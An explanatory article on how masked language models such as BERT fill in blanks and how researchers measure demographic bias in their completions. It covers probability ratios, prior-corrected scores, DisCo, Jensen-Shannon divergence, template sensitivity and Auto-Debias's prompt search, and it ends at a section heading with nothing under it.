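# Finding and reducing demographic bias in masked language model completions

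## How masked language models fill in a blank

A masked language model is a program that predicts words missing from a text, using the words on both sides of each gap. For each gap, it assigns a probability to each of the tens of thousands of entries in its fixed vocabulary. The best-known model of this kind is BERT, which Google published in 2018. Its training exercise comes from the cloze procedure, a 1953 method for measuring a passage's readability by having people restore its missing words (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

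The model's predictions can change with the person a sentence mentions. In an example from *Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022), BERT completes "The man had a job as ___" with "manager", but completes the same sentence about a woman with "receptionist". "Man" and "woman" are group words, which name or signal a demographic group. "Manager" and "receptionist" are attribute words, which may be stereotypically tied to a group. A prompt is the text around the blank, including a slot for a group word. A completion is the model's prediction for the blank, either the top word or the whole set of probabilities. Researchers who study demographic bias in these models measure how much completions differ between groups, look for the prompts on which they differ most, and try to retrain or edit the model to reduce these differences.

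### From text to probabilities

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokeniser first splits the text, keeping common words whole and cutting up rare ones, because the vocabulary is limited (about 30,000 tokens in BERT). *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) shows how "This is preposterous!" might be split into "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and the exclamation mark. Each blank holds one token, so in a bias test, a job title that the tokeniser cuts into three pieces can never fill a single blank, however strongly the model ties it to one group.

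The model then converts each token into a vector, which in the smaller version of BERT is a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers revise these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes information from all the tokens in the input into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector at the blank depends on the whole sentence, including the group word.

From that final vector the model computes a score $s_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

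$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s_v)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(s_u)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. No word gets a probability of exactly zero. The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "manager" in the completion for women means lowering the probability of other words.

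### Training on hidden words

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random and had the model predict them. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. In their example, "hairy" is chosen from "my dog is hairy", and the model usually receives "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. They used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in later use. Since any word in the input might be wrong, the model also has to compute a useful vector for every token, not only the blanks.

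The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p(w)$, where $p(w)$ is the probability the model gave to the original token $w$. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, in small steps that lower the average penalty. BERT's training took a million steps, about 40 passes over 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. BERT was also trained on next sentence prediction, which is the task of deciding whether the second of two stretches of text actually followed the first.

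BERT is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and turns it into vectors. GPT models are decoders, which write text from left to right and predict each token only from the earlier ones. To fill the blank in "The doctor presented ___ research at the conference", an example from *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026), an encoder uses the words on both sides, while a decoder has only "The doctor presented". Masking makes two-sided training possible, because without it information about each word could reach its own prediction through its neighbours' vectors, making the task trivial. Two-sided training also makes encoders poor at writing long passages. *NeoMME* (2026) reports that in a comparison of the two designs with matched sizes, data and training, encoders did better at classification and search, and decoders did better at generating text.

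All of this is pretraining, which needs no human labels. Hardly anyone uses the pretrained model as it stands. Developers fine-tune it by adding a small output layer and training all the parameters further on labelled examples of one task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. For a choice between two labels, the new layer adds only about 1,500 weights to the smaller BERT's 110 million pretrained parameters. Devlin and colleagues pretrained for four days on multiple chips, but could reproduce any of their fine-tuning results in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, AI hardware that Google rents out. Because pretraining takes so much more computation, most researchers build on a model that somebody else pretrained, as Chang and Bergen note, and so a very large number of systems are built on a handful of pretrained models.

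### BERT and its relatives

Bias researchers mostly test BERT and three models that followed it within about a year. In *RoBERTa* (2019), Liu, Ott and colleagues kept BERT's architecture and changed the training. They used ten times as much text, adding news articles, web pages that Reddit users had shared, and story-like web text. They dropped next sentence prediction, which turned out not to help, and drew new masks each time a sequence appeared. BERT's original code fixed the masks in advance, so training repeated each masked version of a sequence about four times. They also built RoBERTa's vocabulary from bytes, which lets it encode any text.

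In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to save memory by making all twelve layers share one set of weights, so any later edit to those weights changes every layer. They also shrank the table that holds a vector for each vocabulary entry. BERT's table has 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, about 23 million in all. ALBERT stores rows of 128 numbers and one small matrix that expands them to 768, about 3.9 million together. They replaced next sentence prediction with the harder task of telling whether two consecutive passages are in the right order, and they allowed masks to cover runs of up to three words.

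Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a model with half of BERT's layers to imitate BERT, a technique called distillation. The smaller model learns from the correct word and from the probabilities BERT gives to every word. For "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ___", BERT gives the highest probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to many other sensible words, such as "future" and "story". The smaller model keeps 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks and runs 60% faster. It probably also copies BERT's differences between groups, since they are part of the same probabilities.

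*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ModernBERT, a newer encoder that hides 30% of the tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% and 512 for BERT. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) describes two model families that build on ModernBERT's design. Ettin ranges from 17 million to a billion parameters, and mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages.

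The table gives the base size of each model. Most of its exact vocabulary sizes come from *A Comparative Evaluation Of Transformer Models For De-Identification Of Clinical Text Data* (2022), which compares how well BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT find personal details in medical records.

| Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 30,522 | 16 GB: books, Wikipedia |
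| RoBERTa | 124 million | 50,265 | 160 GB: the same plus news, web pages, stories |
| ALBERT | 12 million | 30,000 | 16 GB, as BERT, for the baseline models |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | as BERT | as BERT |
| ModernBERT | 149 million | 50,368 | 2 trillion tokens: web, code, scientific papers |

BERT and RoBERTa therefore spread their probability over different lists of tokens. A probability of 2% for a word in one model is not quite equivalent to 2% in the other, so comparisons between groups are safest within a single model.

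### How much encoders are still used

Encoders have developed more slowly than decoders since 2019, according to *UltraBERT* (2026), and they get little public attention, but they are widely used. Most developers who want a model they can run themselves download it from Hugging Face, a public repository. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) uses data from October 2025 and covers the publishers behind 80% of the site's downloads. Text encoders made up more than 45% of those publishers' downloads, and text decoders made up 9.5%. BERT accounted for 64% of Google's downloads. RoBERTa accounted for 48% of Meta's, compared with 9% for Meta's much better-known Llama models.

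The 2026 numbers look similar. TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) reports about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder for search. It also reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026. Hugging Face's *BERT community* page lists 41.8 million downloads for the most popular version of BERT itself.

A download is a request for a model's files, so an automated pipeline that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds to these download counts each year. Friedman (2026), in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, warns against reading the counts as shares of computing spend. The counts also leave out commercial chatbots, which customers use over the internet without downloading anything. They do support the conclusion that a lot of running software still contains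 a model of BERT's type.

Much of that software runs in the background. Warner and colleagues list semantic search (including the step that finds documents for a chatbot to draw on), text classification, detecting toxic prompts before a chatbot answers them, and routing queries between systems. Almost none of these pipelines fill in blanks for users. Warner and colleagues found in 2024 that many of them still used the original BERT.

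### Group words, attribute words and the training text

Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the documentation page for one version of BERT, prints real completions for a prompt close to the one from Guo and colleagues. These are the five most probable words for each group word:

| "The man worked as a ___" | | "The woman worked as a ___" | |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 4.8% | nurse | 16.9% |
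| waiter | 3.7% | waitress | 15.0% |
| cop | 3.6% | maid | 5.6% |
| detective | 3.1% | housekeeper | 4.8% |
| doctor | 2.7% | cook | 3.0% |

No word is on both lists. "Nurse" is not in the top five for the man, so its probability there is at most 2.7%, and it is at least six times as probable for the woman. The probability is also more concentrated for the woman, whose top five words hold 45% of it, compared with 18% for the man. Comparing only the top words, as with "manager" and "receptionist", would miss this difference. The difference between "waiter" and "waitress" is partly due to English grammar, and deciding which of these differences amount to bias requires an argument.

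Guo and colleagues put group words into matched sets, so that one can swap a word for its counterpart without changing the rest of the prompt. For gender these are pairs such as "he" and "she". For religion they can be triples, such as "jew", "christian" and "muslim". If $x(c)$ is the prompt $x$ with group word $c$ in its slot, the softmax gives a probability $p(v \mid x(c))$ for every token $v$, and one compares these probabilities across different $c$. One can also put the blank where the group word would go. Gandhi and colleagues report that, in the sentence about the doctor's research, language models disproportionately favour "his" over "her".

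The model learns such associations from its training text because of how the training penalty works. If "nurse" filled the blank in 17 of every 100 training sentences that began "The woman worked as a", the average penalty on those sentences would be lowest when the model gave "nurse" a probability of exactly 0.17. Training therefore pushes the model to reproduce the proportions in what people wrote, whether or not those match the proportions in the workforce. The model also applies patterns from related sentences, so it can strongly associate a word with a prompt that never appeared in its training data. Even text that isn't hateful can produce these associations. Hugging Face acknowledges that BERT's training data of books and encyclopedia articles might be considered "fairly neutral", but the same page shows the completions above.

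A system built on BERT starts from the parameters that produced these numbers. Guo and colleagues list several tasks where the associations could do harm, including sentiment classification, sorting clinical notes, and coreference (working out whom a word like "she" refers to). A coreference system that ties nursing to women could link "she" to the nurse in a sentence where it meant the surgeon. Hugging Face states on its page that the bias "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model", but offers no test of that claim. Fine-tuning discards the layer that scores words for the blank and adjusts all the other weights, so a sixfold gap on "nurse" may not carry over to a decision about a real person at the same size, or at all.

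## How to measure the difference between completions

The simplest measure of a difference between completions is the ratio of two probabilities, such as BERT's gap of at least sixfold on "nurse". For any word $v$ it is

$$r(v) = \frac{p(v \mid x(\text{woman}))}{p(v \mid x(\text{man}))}$$

and a value of 1 means parity. Researchers often take its logarithm, which gives a word six times as probable for women and a word six times as probable for men scores of equal size and opposite sign (1.79 and −1.79). The ratio leaves out how often the model uses the word at all. A difference between 0.001% and 0.006% counts as much as one between 5% and 30%, though only the second would affect many completions. Someone also has to choose the word in advance.

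The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) gives a formula that uses lists of words instead. It divides the total probability of the female-associated words by the total for the female- and male-associated words together, then averages the result over prompts. If the female list gets 6% and the male list 2%, the share is 0.75, where 0.5 is parity. Common words dominate the sums, so even a large ratio on a rare word hardly changes the result.

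### Correcting for how common a group word is

When the blank replaces the group word, as in "___ is a programmer", BERT might prefer "he" to "she" only because "he" is the more common word in such sentences. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this in four steps:

1. Write a template with a slot for a group word $g$ and a slot for an attribute word $a$.
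2. Blank the group word and record its probability, $p(g \mid a)$.
3. Blank both words ("___ is a ___") and record the group word's probability again. This is the prior, $p(g)$.
4. Compute $\log \frac{p(g \mid a)}{p(g)}$.

The bias score for an attribute word is the result for "he" minus the result for "she", so a positive score means the model associates the word more with "he" than with "she".

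An invented example shows why the correction matters. Suppose that with both words blank, a model gives "he" 0.8 and "she" 0.2. Suppose it also gives "nurse" a probability of 0.01 after "he" and 0.03 after "she". If we blank the attribute word, "nurse" is three times as probable for women. If we blank the group word, Bayes' rule weighs 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for "he" against 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 for "she", so the model fills "___ is a nurse" with "he" 57% of the time. One test finds that the model ties nursing to women, and the other that it expects a nurse to be a man. Both are right, because

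$$\log \frac{p(\text{he} \mid a)}{p(\text{she} \mid a)} = \log \frac{p(a \mid \text{he})}{p(a \mid \text{she})} + \log \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

and the last term, the base rate, is large here. Kurita and colleagues' score subtracts that term. In the example it comes to −1.10, the logarithm of one third, which is what we get by blanking the attribute word.

The equation is exact only if the model's predictions for the different blanks fit a single joint distribution. BERT's training doesn't enforce this, so the two approaches can disagree on a real model even after the correction. The correction can also remove a difference that matters, because a system that resolves nearly every ambiguous pronoun to a man does harm even if the cause is a base rate.

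Kurita and colleagues applied the score to BERT with the template "[he/she] is [attribute]". The score leaned male for 88.5% of the job titles in a sample of well-paid public employees, 80.0% of 234 positive character traits, and 78.9% of 292 negative ones. The two trait figures are too close for the score to reflect a flattering view of men. The score compares each trait with the other words the model predicts in "___ is ___", so if most trait adjectives lean male, other likely completions must lean female.

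### Counting the top completions

The measures so far need a list of suspect words. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced DisCo ("discovery of correlations"), a measure that also finds the words. They wrote templates such as "[person] studied ___ at college" and filled the person slot with many male and female entries. One version uses first names that belong to one gender more than 80% of the time in US Social Security records, and the other uses nouns such as "the poetess". For each entry, they kept the model's three most probable completions. They then used a chi-squared test to check whether each completion appeared equally often for male and female entries, with a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests. DisCo is the number of completions with a significant gender difference,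 averaged over templates.

The base-size BERT scored 3.7 with names and 0.8 with nouns, and the base-size ALBERT scored 3.7 and 0.4. When Webster and colleagues grouped the names and nouns at random instead of by gender, the scores were 0.0 or 0.1, so chance explains very little of the original scores. "Art" and "music" were consistently gendered as subjects of study.

DisCo uses only the ranking of the words and ignores any word below third place. If "nurse" came first for women with a probability of 90% and first for men with 40%, DisCo would register no difference. Webster and colleagues kept so few completions because the shape of the distribution varies a lot between models. The score has no fixed maximum, since each extra name can add three more completions. A longer list of names also lets the test detect smaller differences. We therefore can't conclude from the scores of 3.7 and 0.8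 that BERT treats names more unequally than nouns.

### Comparing whole distributions

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) takes the log ratio for every word and averages these ratios, weighting each word by its probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Rare words therefore count for little, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Suppose there are two attribute words, "manager" and "receptionist". The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after "he", and 0.3 and 0.7 after "she". With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat,

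$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{he} \,\|\, \text{she}) = 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.3} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.7} \approx 0.53$$

The KL divergence in the other direction is 0.58, so the value depends on which group comes first. This is awkward when neither group is the standard for the other. KL also grows without bound as $q(v)$ approaches zero for a word to which $p$ gives substantial probability.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) solves both problems by comparing each group with the average of all groups. Guo and colleagues use it in Auto-Debias, both to search for prompts and to retrain the model. For $m$ groups with distributions $p_1, \dots, p_m$ it is

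$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_1, \dots, p_m) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i$$

In the example, the average distribution is (0.55, 0.45). The divergence from it is 0.138 for "he" and 0.127 for "she", so the JSD is about 0.13 nats. The maximum JSD for $m$ groups is $\ln m$, reached when no two groups share any completion. This maximum is 0.69 nats for two groups and 1.10 for three.

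The JSD also measures how much a completion reveals about the group. Imagine that we draw a group $G$ at random, with equal chances, put its group word into the prompt, and then draw a completion $W$ from the model's distribution. The probability of group $i$ together with word $v$ is $\frac{1}{m} p_i(v)$. The overall probability of $v$ is $\bar{p}(v)$. The mutual information between $G$ and $W$, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is then

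$$I(G; W) = \sum_{i} \sum_{v} \frac{1}{m}\, p_i(v) \log \frac{\frac{1}{m}\, p_i(v)}{\frac{1}{m}\, \bar{p}(v)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

which is the JSD. Before we see the completion, our uncertainty about the group is 0.69 nats. If the word is "manager", the chance that the prompt contained "he" is 0.8/1.1, or 73%. If the word is "receptionist", it is 22%. Our remaining uncertainty averages 0.56 nats, and the drop is the JSD of 0.13. Someone who guessed the group from the completion would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses a version with unequal weights, for groups that aren't equally common, to measure how far a noun's grammatical gender affects the adjectives people choose for it.

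Using a single number for the whole distribution has drawbacks. The JSD would stay the same if we swapped the probabilities for "he" and "she", so it can't distinguish a stereotype from its opposite. If we compare three religions, it doesn't show which one differs from the other two. The score also depends on the word list. Over the whole vocabulary, gendered words such as "waiter" and "waitress" would add to the score along with "manager" and "receptionist". Over a short list, we usually rescale the probabilities to add up to one, as in the example, which hides how often the model uses the listed words. Probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 would give the same (0.8, 0.2).

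Researchers now use JSD on generated text as well. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares the adjectives in stories that language models write about male and female characters. For Llama-3.1-8B, the median JSD was higher in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Qwen-3-8B, the two groups of languages were about equal.

### Words that span several tokens

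These measures all need the probability of a word, but the model gives probabilities for tokens. The easy solution is to leave out any word that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. Kurita and colleagues did this when comparing their score with an older test based on word vectors, and found only five of that test's African American names in BERT's vocabulary. For their own score, they replaced the names with "black" and "white", which may not carry the same associations. Leaving out split words removes names that were rare in the training text, and these often belong to the groups one most wants to test.

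The alternative is to use one blank per piece and multiply the probabilities. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) does this for group words, as is common practice. If a word's three pieces have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the word gets a probability of 0.01. But BERT predicts each blank independently of what fills the others, so the product isn't really the probability of the whole word, and the number of blanks reveals the word's length. *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?* (Aribandi, Tay and Metzler, 2021) points out a related problem with CrowS-Pairs, a standard bias test that multiplies probabilities across a sentence, which is that badly calibrated probabilities distort the result more as the number of factors grows.

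Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces distorts some measures more than others. In a ratio for one attribute word, both groups' products have the same number of factors, so much of the distortion cancels. In a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) over a list, a title split into three pieces gets a tiny probability for every group, so it contributes almost nothing, even if one group's probability is many times another's.

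### What hand-written prompts found

Most early tests used prompts that researchers wrote themselves. Parra (2024), in *UnMASKed*, gave six models prompts such as "___ is a hair stylist", in seven job categories. For each prompt Parra added up the probabilities of "he", "him" and "his", and did the same for "she", "her" and "hers". The effect size for a category is the chance that a randomly chosen male total is higher than a randomly chosen female one, so 0.5 is parity. BERT scored 1.00 for science and technology, 0.99 for finance, 0.94 for sports, 0.91 for service management, 0.81 for health and 0.80 for art and design. Only fashion leaned female, at 0.16. (Parra gives 100 prompts per category, but the test statistics fit 60.)

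These raw probabilities are not corrected for base rates, so a general tendency to predict "he" would raise the score in every category. That probably explains why service management and art and design leaned male, although Parra had classed both as stereotypically female. The lack of correction also weakens Parra's finding that multilingual models are less biased, which is based on their scores being closer to 0.5 in 14 of 21 comparisons. The multilingual DistilBERT scored lower than the English one in all seven categories, as it would if it were simply more likely to predict "she" overall. Science and technology still scored highest and fashion lowest.

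In *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, Li, Khot and colleagues (2020) put both candidate names in the prompt, as in "John got off the flight to visit Mary. ___ was a senator." Nothing in the text favours either name, so any steady preference comes from the model. They applied this method, UnQover, to five masked language models and to question-answering systems they fine-tuned from those models. Their gender test combined 140 names with 70 occupations to produce about 1.4 million examples.

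They found that raw probabilities could be badly misleading. These are the probabilities that a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave to each name:

| Text | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
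| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

From the top row alone, the model seems to take Jennifer for the hunter. But swapping the names reverses its answer, and when Gerald comes first it picks Jennifer for both the question and its negation. Li and colleagues cancel these errors by averaging over both orders and subtracting the probability for the negated question. If $S(x \mid a)$ is the average probability of name $x$ over the two orders, and $\bar{a}$ is the negated attribute, then

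$$B(x) = S(x \mid a) - S(x \mid \bar{a}), \qquad C(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[B(x_1) - B(x_2)\right]$$

For Gerald, $B$ is 0.40 − 0.235 = 0.165, and for Jennifer it is 0.59 − 0.74 = −0.15. $C$ is therefore about 0.16 in favour of Gerald as the hunter. (Li and colleagues print 0.31, which leaves out the half in their own formula.)

In the five masked language models, swapping the order changed a name's probability by 0.17 to 0.25 on average, and the average probability was in the same range. The errors on negated sentences were even larger. Stereotypes remained after the correction. "Nurse", "model" and "dancer" were among the ten most female-leaning occupations in every system fine-tuned on SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Larger question-answering models usually had stronger biases.

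The correction depends on the model responding to the negation. If "never" had no effect on a model's predictions, $B$ would be zero for both names and the model would look unbiased even if it favored one of them. Li and colleagues chose "never" and antonyms because the models handled "isn't" even worse.

### How much the wording matters

UnQover's gender test still rests on four hand-written templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, checked how far such results depend on the exact words. They took Kurita and colleagues' trait template, reworded it in four ways that keep roughly the same meaning, and computed the same score on the base-size RoBERTa. The table gives the original and the two rewordings they single out:

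| Template | Positive traits leaning male | Negative traits leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| [he/she] is [trait] | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| [he/she] was [trait] | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| [he/she] can be described as [trait] | 6.09% | 2.74% |

A change of tense turned a model that mostly linked traits to women into one that mostly linked them to men. Part of this may come from the score itself. The correction for base rates subtracts the same number from every trait's score in a given template, so if rewording changes that number, all the scores move together, as those for positive and negative traits do in the table. Counting only whether each trait scores above or below zero then turns a modest shift in scores into a huge shift in the percentage. The result is strong evidence against treating one template's percentage as a property of the model, and weaker evidence that the model's associations with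 particular traits are unstable. But Seshadri and colleagues found that bias measurements for ordinary classifiers are also sensitive to rewording. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the system favoured men, women or neither.

In more recent work on masked language models, Shrestha and colleagues also found that the template affects the measured bias. They used six templates, and their statistical model estimates the effect of gender while letting the average vary randomly by template and by trait word. It gives more weight to sentences that the language model scores as more natural. In the large version of BERT, templates such as "my father is cautious" gave a male-leaning score of 2.49 for words about empathy, while templates with the word "personality", such as "she is known for her cautious personality", gave 0.07. The other eight groups of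 traits followed the same pattern, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the "personality" templates detected no bias.

Most of the newest evidence comes from chat models, which answer questions instead of filling blanks, and rewording usually has milder effects on them. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) tested three wordings of a question-answering benchmark. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475, but no model's score changed sign. The ranking of the models did change. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though a software change between those runs may have contributed. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports shifts of only 0.01 to 0.02 for one older model, MPT-7B, under two kinds of paraphrase. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), where models rate a place's residents, rewording mostly changed how often GPT-6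 Luna refused to answer. In one setting, its refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

Templates may also exaggerate differences. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) finds that the distance between two groups' sentences in a model's internal vectors falls by about half or more when natural paraphrases replace template sentences. It is not known whether differences between completions shrink in the same way.

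Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is just noise. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight chat models about 200 stereotypes in five equivalent wordings, and 17.1% of the answers changed at least once. In a fairer comparison, answers changed 10.5% of the time across three wordings and 6.3% of the time when the same question was repeated three times. Gan and colleagues also estimated the error of a test limited to 200 responses per model. A test that used one template for all 200 differed from the full benchmark's bias score by 10.6 percentage points on average, while one that drew them at random from 360 templates differed by 1.9. The templates also varied the task and the model's assigned role, so wording accounts for only part of that gap. Still, the easiest way to improve a hand-written test is to use many more prompts. Guo and colleagues considered hand-writing prompts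 too laborious and the models too sensitive to them, so they had a program search for prompts instead. However, the program selects the prompts with the largest differences, which may not be typical.

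## Searching for the prompts on which groups diverge most

Auto-Debias builds prompts one word at a time and keeps the ones with the highest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between groups. The search uses the matched group words, attribute words and a list of candidate prompt words. The attribute words come from lists compiled by earlier researchers. For the prompt words, Guo and colleagues used the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia because BERT's vocabulary contains punctuation, word pieces and meaningless strings.

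The search works like this:

1. Take each of the 5,000 words as a candidate prompt.
2. Put a group word before the candidate and a blank after it, as in "he professional ___". Do the same with the matching group word ("she professional ___").
3. Read off the model's probabilities for the attribute words at the blank, and compute the JSD between the groups.
4. Keep the 100 candidates with the highest JSD and add them to the final collection.
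5. Extend each of those 100 with every one of the 5,000 words, and return to step 2 with the 500,000 results. Stop once step 4 has picked the best five-word prompts.

The final collection has 100 prompts of each length from one to five words, or 500 in total.

This is a beam search, a method that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each stage instead of trying everything. There are $5{,}000^5$ possible five-word prompts, or about $3 \times 10^{18}$. The beam search scores far fewer:

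$$5{,}000 + 4 \times 100 \times 5{,}000 = 2{,}005{,}000$$

Each prompt needs one run of the model per group word, so one gender pair takes about 4 million runs, and a set of three religions about 6 million. Guo and colleagues used a list of gender pairs, but their pseudocode doesn't show how the search combines them. If it scores every pair, ten pairs would take 40 million runs. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 20 hours for Auto-Debias on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and half an hour for their own method, HEIMAT, which fills in templates instead of searching.

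This shortcut can miss prompts on which the groups diverge strongly, because a prompt can enter the collection only if every shorter version of it ranked in the top 100. To reach "she had a job as ___", for example, the search would have to keep "she had ___" and then "she had a ___". Many ordinary phrases begin with words that barely separate the groups, so the highest JSD that the search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

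### An unstated detail in the score

The JSD compares distributions that add up to one, but the probabilities of the attribute words alone add up to less. Guo and colleagues define the JSD as a sum over the whole vocabulary, then note in their algorithm that they consider only the attribute words. They don't say whether they rescale those words' probabilities to add up to one. Three invented prompts show how much depends on this, with "manager" and "receptionist" as the only attribute words:

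| Prompt | After "he" | After "she" | JSD, rescaled | JSD, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.066 |
| B | 0.0004, 0.0001 | 0.00015, 0.00035 | 0.13 | 0.000066 |
| C | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.005, 0.005 | 0 | 0.021 |

With rescaling, A and B score the same, so the search could select many prompts like B, on which the model almost never predicts a job title. The search would also discard C, on which both titles are ten times as probable for men. Without rescaling, it would favour prompts that make the attribute words likely.

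Published descriptions of the training step conflict as well. Guo and colleagues write that it uses a list of stereotyped words, while *General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) says it uses the model's entire vocabulary. Such details are worth settling because *Mind Your Bias* (2022) found that minor design decisions and coding errors substantially changed bias test scores on models of this kind. Guo and colleagues released their code, which is a good starting point for comparing JSD values with theirs.

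### The prompts it found

These are some of the prompts that the search found for BERT and gender:

| Length | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | substitute, premier, united, became, liberal, professional, political |
| 2 | united domestic, substitute foreign, professional domestic |
| 3 | professional domestic real, bulgarian domestic assisted, former united free |
| 4 | former united choice for, professional domestic central victoria |
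| 5 | former united choice for new, united former feature right and |

With the group word and the blank added, the model's input is "she professional domestic real ___", which nobody would write. Only a few of the shortest prompts make grammatical sentences, such as "she became ___". The prompts also overlap, because every longer prompt extends one already in the collection. For example, "professional domestic" begins two of the longer examples, and "former united choice for" appears again with "new" on the end. The 500 prompts are therefore much less varied than 500 unrelated prompts would be.

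Guo and colleagues point out that the prompts include words related to stereotypes, such as "professional", "political" and "liberal". But the prompts may instead reflect football, since "united" appears in nine of the sixteen longer examples they print, and "substitute" and "premier" also appear. "Manager" is a common word in writing about football, and most of the people in an encyclopedia's football articles are probably men. If so, the prompts are better evidence about sports articles than about how BERT treats men and women at work.

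### Where the idea came from

Guo and colleagues expected ungrammatical prompts because earlier automated searches had produced them too. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed one such search, *AutoPrompt*, to find out what masked language models know without fine-tuning them. To test for sentiment, one can add "this movie was ___" to a film review and compare the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". BERT classified 63.2% of the test reviews correctly with this hand-written prompt and 82.3% with a prompt that AutoPrompt found. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 91.4%, and its best prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". AutoPrompt also chose which words counted as positive or negative, so the prompt explains only part of the gain.

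AutoPrompt starts with mask symbols in place of the prompt words and replaces them step by step. Let $e_w$ be the vector that represents token $w$ in the model's input, and let $y$ be the correct label for an input $x$. For one position in the prompt, the program ranks every token in the vocabulary by

$$e_w^{\top} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x)$$

where the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a small change to the vector at that position would raise the log probability of the correct label fastest. The product estimates how much token $w$ would help there. The program then runs the model on only the top few candidates, between 10 and 100 in these experiments. Ranking the whole vocabulary costs about as much as one run forward and one backward through the model, whereas Auto-Debias runs the model on all 500,000 extensions at each length. The JSD has a gradient too, so the same shortcut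 would probably work for biased prompts.

Shin and colleagues also searched for prompts that draw out facts, such as the instrument a musician plays. BERT's top answer was right 31.1% of the time with hand-written prompts and 43.3% with searched ones. They barred proper nouns and any token that was a correct answer in the training data from the prompts, since a prompt could otherwise raise accuracy just by containing common answers. They also chose prompts on one set of examples and measured accuracy on another. Even so, when one label was much more common than the others, the search often found prompts that only made that label more likely.

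AutoPrompt's prompts can be checked against correct answers. If a nonsensical prompt classifies 82% of unseen reviews correctly, it must be using something the model learned about sentiment. Auto-Debias has no such check, because it searches for the prompts that maximise the JSD itself.

### Searching with phrases

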